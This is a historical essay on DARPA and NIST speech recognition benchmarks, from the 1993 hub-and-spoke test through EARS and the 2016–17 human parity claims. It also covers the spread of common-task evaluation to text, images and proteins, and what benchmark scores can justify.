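The November 1993 test was an attempt to settle the argument over conditions. In *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues describe a compulsory "hub" test and nine optional "spokes", each on a particular problem. Eleven research groups took part, five of them from outside the ARPA programme.

The hub came in a large version and a 5,000-word version for laboratories whose computers could not handle the large one. Nine groups took the large version and five took the small one, with a few taking both. On either version, a group had to run its system once under fixed conditions, so that NIST could compare how well the systems modelled sound. For the large version, these conditions were about 62 hours of training speech and a supplied table of three-word sequences, estimated from 35 million words of the *Journal*. Each group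 could also submit a run with any training and grammar it liked, to show what it could do without those limits.

In the controlled run of the large hub, word error rates ranged from 11.7% to 19.0%. LIMSI, a French laboratory, had the lowest, but its lead over a Cambridge University group was not statistically significant. Its rate was less than a third of the 37.9% of February 1992. Some of that fall was real progress, but the laboratories also had about five times as much speaker-independent training speech as in the pilot, and more time to adapt their systems.

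NIST noticed that nearly every system had trouble with three of the ten speakers. All three talked at 165 to 175 words a minute, while the other seven ranged from about 115 to 145. With so few speakers, the difficulty of the test depended heavily on who happened to be chosen.

On the spokes a laboratory ran its system with and without a remedy for some mismatch between the training speech and the test speech.

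| Problem | Laboratory | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native speakers | BBN | 32.0% | 14.5% |
| Unfamiliar microphones | CMU | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Telephone handset | BBN | 29.3% | 12.5% |
| Spontaneous dictation | BBN | 24.7% | 19.1% |

Recognisers would meet these problems outside the laboratory, and the naval tests had mostly left them out. The design gave researchers a reason to work on them and a fair way to show that a remedy helped. But no spoke attracted more than three laboratories, and the one that used articles from a different newspaper attracted none. Kubala and colleagues also warn against comparing laboratories on the spokes, since each laboratory could choose its own training and grammar. Competition between laboratories remained on the hub, which used clean speech read into a good microphone.

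### Telephone conversations and news broadcasts

Switchboard, which Texas Instruments recorded in 1990 and 1991, contains about 2,400 telephone conversations among 543 people. An automatic operator connected two strangers and suggested a topic. People in conversation interrupt each other, abandon sentences and drop syllables, and a telephone line removes much of the sound that helps distinguish consonants. Researchers also had no text comparable to the *Journal*'s 50 million words, because hardly anybody writes the way people talk on the phone.

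Liberman recalls a word error rate of about 90% on the first Switchboard trial, and the closest measured results make that believable. In November 1993, Dragon's recogniser, with no adjustment for the telephone, had an error rate of 65.4% on *Wall Street Journal* sentences read into a handset, though a fault in the recordings probably made that figure worse. On spontaneous dictation recorded with a good microphone in 1992, the lowest error rates were 55.8% without spoken punctuation and 45.5% with it. Switchboard combined telephone sound with spontaneous speech and added a second speaker, so a recogniser built for read speech could easily have got most words wrong. Still, 90% is a poor baseline for measuring progress, because it would reflect a system that nobody had yet adapted to the task.

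The broadcast news tests ran from 1996 to 1999, according to NIST's *Benchmark Tests* page. Newsreaders speak clearly, but news programmes also contain interviews over bad lines, music under speech and changes of speaker without warning. The best word error rate fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998 (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*). The 1998 round also had a category for systems that took less than ten times as long as the recording, and the best of those scored 16.1%, about the same as the best result from 1997.

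Recognition of telephone conversation improved more slowly. In 1997, Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared recognisers with human listeners on several of the corpora and put the machine error rate on Switchboard at 43%.

| Material | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Management, no grammar | 17% | 2% |
| Read business news | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Switchboard | 43% | 4% |

People made roughly a tenth as many errors in each case. Lippmann also pointed out that listeners do well on clearly spoken nonsense sentences, where knowing the subject is of little help. This counts against Pierce's 1969 argument that people recognise speech mainly by guessing what a speaker is likely to mean. Much of the gap between machines and people seemed to come from recognising the sounds, which researchers could work on without first building a computer that understood English.

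### EARS and the claims of human parity

Around 2002, error rates on telephone conversation were still about 25% to 30%. Wayne had returned to DARPA in 2001 and started a programme called EARS (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text). A tutorial at IJCAI (2015), an artificial intelligence conference, lists the funded sites as BBN with LIMSI, SRI and Cambridge. NIST ran the programme's tests under the name Rich Transcription. The first was in April 2002 and covered both broadcast news and telephone speech, according to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page.

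Wayne's target was to cut errors to a fifth in five years. That meant removing about 28% of the remaining errors every year, and would have brought the error rate on telephone conversation down to 5% or 6%. Between May 2002 and September 2004, the joint BBN and LIMSI system cut its errors by 51% on telephone conversation and 47% on broadcast news. Steady progress toward the target would have meant a cut of about 53% by then, so the laboratories were only slightly behind. DARPA ended EARS in 2005 and moved on to a programme centred on translation. Nobody can know whether the laboratories would have kept up that pace for the rest of the five years, though the easier gains usually come first.

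More than a decade later, recognisers that used neural networks reached the level Wayne had wanted. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional transcribers on a telephone test that NIST had first used in 2000. On the Switchboard part, the transcribers' error rate was 5.9% and the system's was 5.8%. On calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3% and 11.0%. IBM then had the same recordings transcribed more carefully, and in 2017 it put human error at 5.1% on the Switchboard part and 6.8% on the calls between friends and relatives. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% on the Switchboard part that August.

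By the end of 2017, the claim of parity was therefore close to true for conversations between strangers, but for family calls it depended on which transcribers one took as the standard. IBM's researchers also noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part of the test appeared in the training data, much the same overlap that Pallett and the laboratories had tried to remove from Resource Management in 1988. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) observed in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that even leading recognisers with impressive benchmark results still struggled when people put them to different uses.

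## How the tests changed research, and who deserves the credit

Liberman argues that DARPA's tests changed how people do research on artificial intelligence, far beyond speech. Kenneth Church, who also works on language and computers, agrees. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* that the Stanford statistician David Donoho considers common tasks a primary reason for the success of machine learning (programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules).

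Liberman found that none of the 34 papers from a 1983 language conference used both published data and a formal metric, while nearly all of 274 papers in 2010 did. These counts don't show that the tests caused the change, since cheap disks and the internet also made data much easier to share in those 27 years. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, credits the tests with keeping funders paying, letting researchers improve systems in small steps, creating a community, and rewarding statistical methods. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

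### Whether scores brought in the money

Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that Wayne restarted funding by emphasising evaluation, and that no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time. The dates make this doubtful, because large-scale speech funding resumed in 1984, before the first draft of the test rules in December 1985.

DARPA also funded plenty of AI research that it judged much more loosely. Programme managers of the period assessed their grantees' talks by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness", according to a passage from Roland's history quoted in Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). Church may be right that speech researchers could not have kept their funding after the 1970s if they had been judged this way, but the claim is too strong for AI research in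 general.

There is a better case that the tests sustained DARPA's funding. DARPA stopped funding speech research in the 1970s when nobody could agree on what five years of work had achieved, but after 1987 it paid for one speech task after another into the 2000s. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the man who led IBM's speech research, Liberman points out that sponsors could cite gradual progress to justify the spending even while speech recognition had no indispensable use.

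Good scores did not guarantee that a programme would continue. DARPA replaced EARS with a programme centred on translation even though the leading system was close to the targets in Wayne's schedule.

### Small steps and constant testing

According to Liberman, Richard Schwartz of BBN complained that the tests were "like being in first grade again" because somebody told researchers exactly what to do and then tested them over and over. Liberman replies that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because the scoring program was public and automatic.

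"Every hour" may be a joke, but researchers did test themselves often enough for NIST to warn in 1990 about overused test sentences. This only partly answers Schwartz, because researchers who tested themselves constantly clearly found the score useful, but somebody else still chose the task.

Liberman also says that error rates on a common task generally fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. With a starting error rate of $E_0$, a floor of $F$ and a yearly reduction of $r$, the error rate after $t$ years is

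$$E_t = F + (E_0 - F)(1 - r)^t$$

If the error rate starts at 40% and the gap between it and a 5% floor shrinks by 20% a year, the rate is 33% after one year and about 16% after five.

BBN's results on naval queries were much less regular. Its speaker-dependent error rate with the word-pair grammar fell by 26%, then 55%, then 15% between tests seven or eight months apart, and the largest fall followed the move to faster machines. Averages over many laboratories and years may be smoother, but the regular pattern looks like a rule of thumb. There is better evidence that small steps add up. Three modest changes that BBN made in 1990 and 1991 cut errors by about a third on an old test set, and the system did at least as well on new sentences.

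### Laboratories that came without pay

Liberman's example of the community is TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, in which research groups search the same collection of documents. DARPA funded four sites, but 40 took part. The speech tests also attracted groups it did not fund, including AT&T and nearly half the groups in the 1993 dictation test.

These groups got data they could not easily have collected themselves, a ranking against the best laboratories, and an account of how the other systems worked. CMU improved SPHINX by taking BBN's advice on pronunciations, which suggests that the two were not competing only for a prize. Unfunded groups may also have hoped for contracts. LIMSI and Cambridge University had the two lowest error rates in the controlled part of the 1993 test, and a decade later DARPA was funding both under EARS.

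The best evidence for Liberman's claim comes from publication records rather than anyone's memory. In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland (2012) sorted papers from 1980 to 2008 by topic and tracked how authors moved between topics. (The Association for Computational Linguistics, or ACL, is the main society for research on language and computers.) They found that the government-sponsored evaluations of 1989 to 1994, including ATIS, brought new people into the field and connected its older subjects to later statistical work. Authors also became much more likely to keep publishing in the field during those years.

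### Why the score favoured statistics

Liberman describes interpreting ambiguous speech as a gambling game. Suppose a program must choose between two words that sound alike, and the first is correct in 95 cases out of 100. A program that has only counted words always picks the first and makes five errors. A linguist writes rules that get all five exceptions right but get eight of the ordinary cases wrong. The linguist's program makes eight errors and scores worse, even though it contains more knowledge of English.

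Computational linguists adopted statistical methods at about the time we would expect if the tests had influenced them. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, date the rise of probabilistic methods in the field to 1988. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that very few papers at ACL conferences were statistical in 1990 and that almost all were ten years later.

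Bob Moore of SRI, who later helped repair the ATIS scoring rules, was one of the converts to statistical methods. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Moore describes hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and feeling sure that they could not be useful. He began to change his mind about five years later, after meeting Jelinek often at DARPA and ACL events.

Speech recognition researchers were using statistics before the tests began. IBM had done so since the 1970s, and BBN brought a hidden Markov model to the first test. The tests probably sped up the shift to statistical methods, especially among people who worked on text and had little contact with speech laboratories before DARPA put them in the same workshops in 1989.

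Xiaochang Li, a historian of communication at Stanford, accepts much of this account but draws a less flattering conclusion. *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, Green's (2026) review of Li's book, quotes Li's view that statistical language processing had an advantage less because it produced the most effective systems than because it produced "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively". In speech, at least, the statistical systems also made fewer errors on sentences they had never processed. Li's point is stronger where the score is a poor measure of the goal, as when ATIS systems lost marks for asking a sensible question.

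### From speech to text and pictures

DARPA applied the method to text while the naval speech tests were still running. In 1987 the Naval Ocean Systems Center, whose staff had helped BBN write the ship queries, held the first Message Understanding Conference, on extracting facts from naval messages. By 1991 participants' systems were filling in forms about terrorist attacks from news reports. They were scored mainly on recall, the share of the required facts that a system found, and precision, the share of its answers that were right.

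NIST started TREC in 1992. Nobody could read a whole collection to find every relevant document, so assessors judged only the documents that the participating systems had ranked highly, and the scoring treated all others as irrelevant. Unfunded participants improved the test because each additional system could find relevant documents the others had missed. However, a later system could lose marks for finding a relevant document that no assessor had read.

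Translation was harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. DARPA's trials of the early 1990s relied on human judges, who were too slow to consult after every small change. In 2001 IBM researchers devised BLEU, a score based on how many short sequences of words a machine's output shares with human translations. It was crude, but a laboratory could compute it as often as it liked, so translation researchers could test each change as they made it, much as speech researchers did.

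The common task method reached image recognition less directly. In the 1990s researchers at Bell Laboratories adapted a NIST collection of handwritten digits into MNIST, which became one of the best-known tests in machine learning. But the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) names a second source alongside DARPA's speech work, the data repository that David Aha set up as a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, so that anyone could download data sets for testing learning programs. Conferences later ran competitions with no DARPA or NIST involvement.

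Image researchers also dropped part of the method. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but people in machine learning put them on the internet. Anyone who downloads MNIST gets the test digits and the right answers along with the training data. Public benchmarks like this keep the shared task and automatic scoring but have no withheld test and usually no meeting where competitors explain their systems.

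Structural biologists keep the test data secret in CASP, which began in 1994. Participants predict the shapes of proteins before the organisers release the measured structures. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, whose system far outperformed earlier methods at CASP, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

### Who had the idea

Published accounts give Wayne much of the credit, but they are less independent than they look because several rely at least partly on Liberman. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) names Jelinek and Wayne as the protagonists and cites Liberman and Church. Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026) credits DARPA and cites Liberman and Donoho, and Donoho took the history from Liberman. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including staff from DARPA and NIST, but they also used a history of speech recognition that Liberman gave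 them. Liberman directed the DARPA-backed Linguistic Data Consortium and has written with Wayne, so he was well placed to know what happened but also had some reason to view it favorably.

Koch and Peterson also credit Allen Sears, who they say proposed the evaluations in 1985. They say Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. The claim about Sears fits the other evidence, but according to AI Magazine, Wayne did not start at DARPA until 1988.

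Koch and Peterson also describe a tidier contest than the one Pallett recorded. They say BBN's statistical system narrowly beat CMU's rule-based one in 1987 and beat it easily a year later, in a competition where the winner got the grant. But in March 1987 the two laboratories processed different sentences from different speakers, so the results couldn't show who won. Both laboratories already worked for DARPA, and CMU was still taking part in 1991, when its own hidden Markov system had the lowest error rate in the speaker-independent test. Koch and Peterson's interviewees were speaking more than thirty years later, and they probably remembered the winning approach more clearly than the test itself.

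Liberman himself traces the idea to Jelinek. From 1972 Jelinek's group at IBM compared algorithms using fixed training and test sets and automatic scoring, and Liberman says Wayne adopted the practice and extended it to competing laboratories. Pallett's papers suggest another origin. His 1986 draft followed the NBS paper of 1985, and he discussed the plans with people from five organisations, none of them IBM. One of the five was Dragon Systems, whose founders had worked on speech at IBM in the 1970s, so they may have passed on some of IBM's practice. Several people may also have had the idea independently.

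Freiesleben and Zezulka note that Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters had already set out many of the same principles, and that he mailed his data to other researchers. But he could not make rival laboratories take the same test on the same day. DARPA could, and NBS had the staff to write and enforce the rules. Pallett therefore has a stronger documented claim than Wayne to credit for designing the speech tests, and Sears was probably the sponsor. Wayne's claim is strongest for the years of expansion, from the planning of larger tasks in 1991 to EARS.

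In its summary of Liberman and Wayne's article, AAAI, the society that publishes AI Magazine, credits the method along with larger collections of data and rapidly growing computing power. In 1990, BBN and Lincoln Laboratory had roughly halved their errors just by training on four times as much speech from each person. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the data from that of the method, because sharing data was part of the method and DARPA paid for much of the data, but computers would have become faster anyway.

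Historians disagree about whether DARPA or IBM began the change. Koch and Peterson date it to DARPA's intervention, which they say moved AI from open-ended science to measurable tasks that outsiders chose. Li starts with IBM, which adopted methods that needed a lot of data before it had enough, partly because it wanted customers for more powerful computers. Li says DARPA's workshops and common tasks then spread those methods to people who worked on text. For speech, putting IBM first fits the dates better. But IBM had no power over competing academic groups, and Koch and Peterson explain more convincingly why those groups accepted a common measure.

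### The penalty for new ideas

In 1996 the speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued in "Towards increasing speech recognition error rates" that a really new approach will usually do worse at first, because it competes with systems that laboratories have spent years tuning. They thought the field should tolerate this. Kutz and colleagues, who favour common tasks, concede that a new method can hardly match one that people have developed for two decades.

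Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, are the usual test case, and people who lived through the period disagree about whether evaluation helped or hurt them. Some of the 26 language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) blamed the emphasis on evaluation for depriving neural networks of funds until 2011. Church and Liberman think that shared benchmarks helped, because researchers previously had no way to tell whether neural networks were any good.

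Both could be right about different years. Neural networks were hard to train on the computers of the 1990s, and a sponsor who looked only at current scores had little reason to pay for them. Then in 2012 a network called AlexNet beat every other kind of system on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by more than ten percentage points. Because all the systems took the same test, sceptics could hardly dispute the result.

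Koch and Peterson think the damage came afterwards. They analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on neural networks grew rapidly after 2013 while work on rival methods stayed flat, so the rivals' share of the field shrank. They argue that when publication depends on getting the best score, the safest career choice is to make a small improvement to the method that already scores best. A later preprint, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that large networks are so opaque that researchers struggle to judge them by anything except a score.

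Koch and Peterson's own history makes it hard to blame the tests alone for narrowing research. They describe many methods competing in the 1990s and 2000s, when benchmarks were already common. Research narrowed only when one method kept improving with more data and computing power while the others did not.

The optional "spoke" tests of 1993 partly remedied this, because laboratories could use them to show that an idea was useful without beating the best system, but few entered.

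The older researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed remembered DARPA's "patient money", which came without required deliverables. Researchers showed small demonstrations, which counted as successes if no machine had done the same thing before. One interviewee blamed the shift to metrics on Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted them every year. Others named Wayne and Sears. By 2001, speech researchers had worked under regular tests for 14 years, so the interviewee who named Tether may be describing when the policy reached other kinds of language research.

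Some regretted the loss of risky projects, while others said that measurement had freed the field from elegant techniques that didn't work. Long-term funding also depended on personal connections. Koch and Peterson quote Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer who benefited from such funding, describing an "in" group of former students of a few leading figures. TREC's 36 unfunded participants could at least get attention for their work by scoring well.

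### What a score can justify

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like an intelligence test. Suppose a system $f$ processes $n$ test examples, and $\ell$ measures the error between its output for an input $x_i$ and the correct answer $y_i$. Its score is the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

A buyer or a sponsor cares about the expected error, the average over all the examples that might have come up. The score is a good estimate of it if the test data are independent of the system, if the examples are independent draws from one source, and if there are enough of them. (Word error rate divides by words instead of examples, but the reasoning carries over.)

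DARPA's testers kept the data independent by withholding it. They met the other two conditions less well, because sentences from one speaker are not independent of each other. Suppose speakers' error rates typically differ from the average by five percentage points. The mean for ten speakers will then typically be off by about $5/\sqrt{10}$, or 1.6 points, however many sentences each reads. A comparison between two laboratories is more reliable, since a fast talker is likely to raise both systems' error rates. The tests were therefore better at ranking recognisers than at predicting how well any of them would work in use.

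Larger conclusions need further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state and support with evidence. For a low error rate on telephone calls between strangers, they might look like this:

| Conclusion | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The system will do as well on new calls between strangers | The new speakers, telephones and topics resemble those in the test |
| It will do as well on family calls | Relatives talk to each other much as strangers do |
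| It transcribes conversation as well as people do | The human transcribers were careful, and the calls are typical of conversation |
| It understands conversation | Nobody could transcribe so well without understanding |

IBM's 2017 system fails the test in the second row because its error rate on conversations between friends and relatives was nearly twice its rate on conversations between strangers. Error rates can't settle the last row, which requires an argument about language.

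The speech tests showed which of several recognisers made fewer errors on new recordings, so critics who would give up on scores altogether go too far in this case. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2025), for example, calls the tables in computational linguistics papers irrelevant to knowledge and objects to their environmental and social harms.

Kutz and colleagues want to bring common tasks to physics and engineering, and they show why the test data must stay hidden. They trained a small neural network 1,000 times to fit the same noisy curve, changing only its random starting values. Every run fitted the training data well, but when the networks extended the curve beyond the training range, the error ran from about 29 to 185, averaging about 67. A researcher with access to the answers could report only the luckiest run and claim less than half the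 average error.

Their remedy is close to what NBS did in 1987, but stricter. In the first test, the laboratories scored their own output, and Pallett had to trust them. In the new scheme, an outside body, Sage Bionetworks, keeps the answers and scores the entries, and competitors must publish the code that produced their results.
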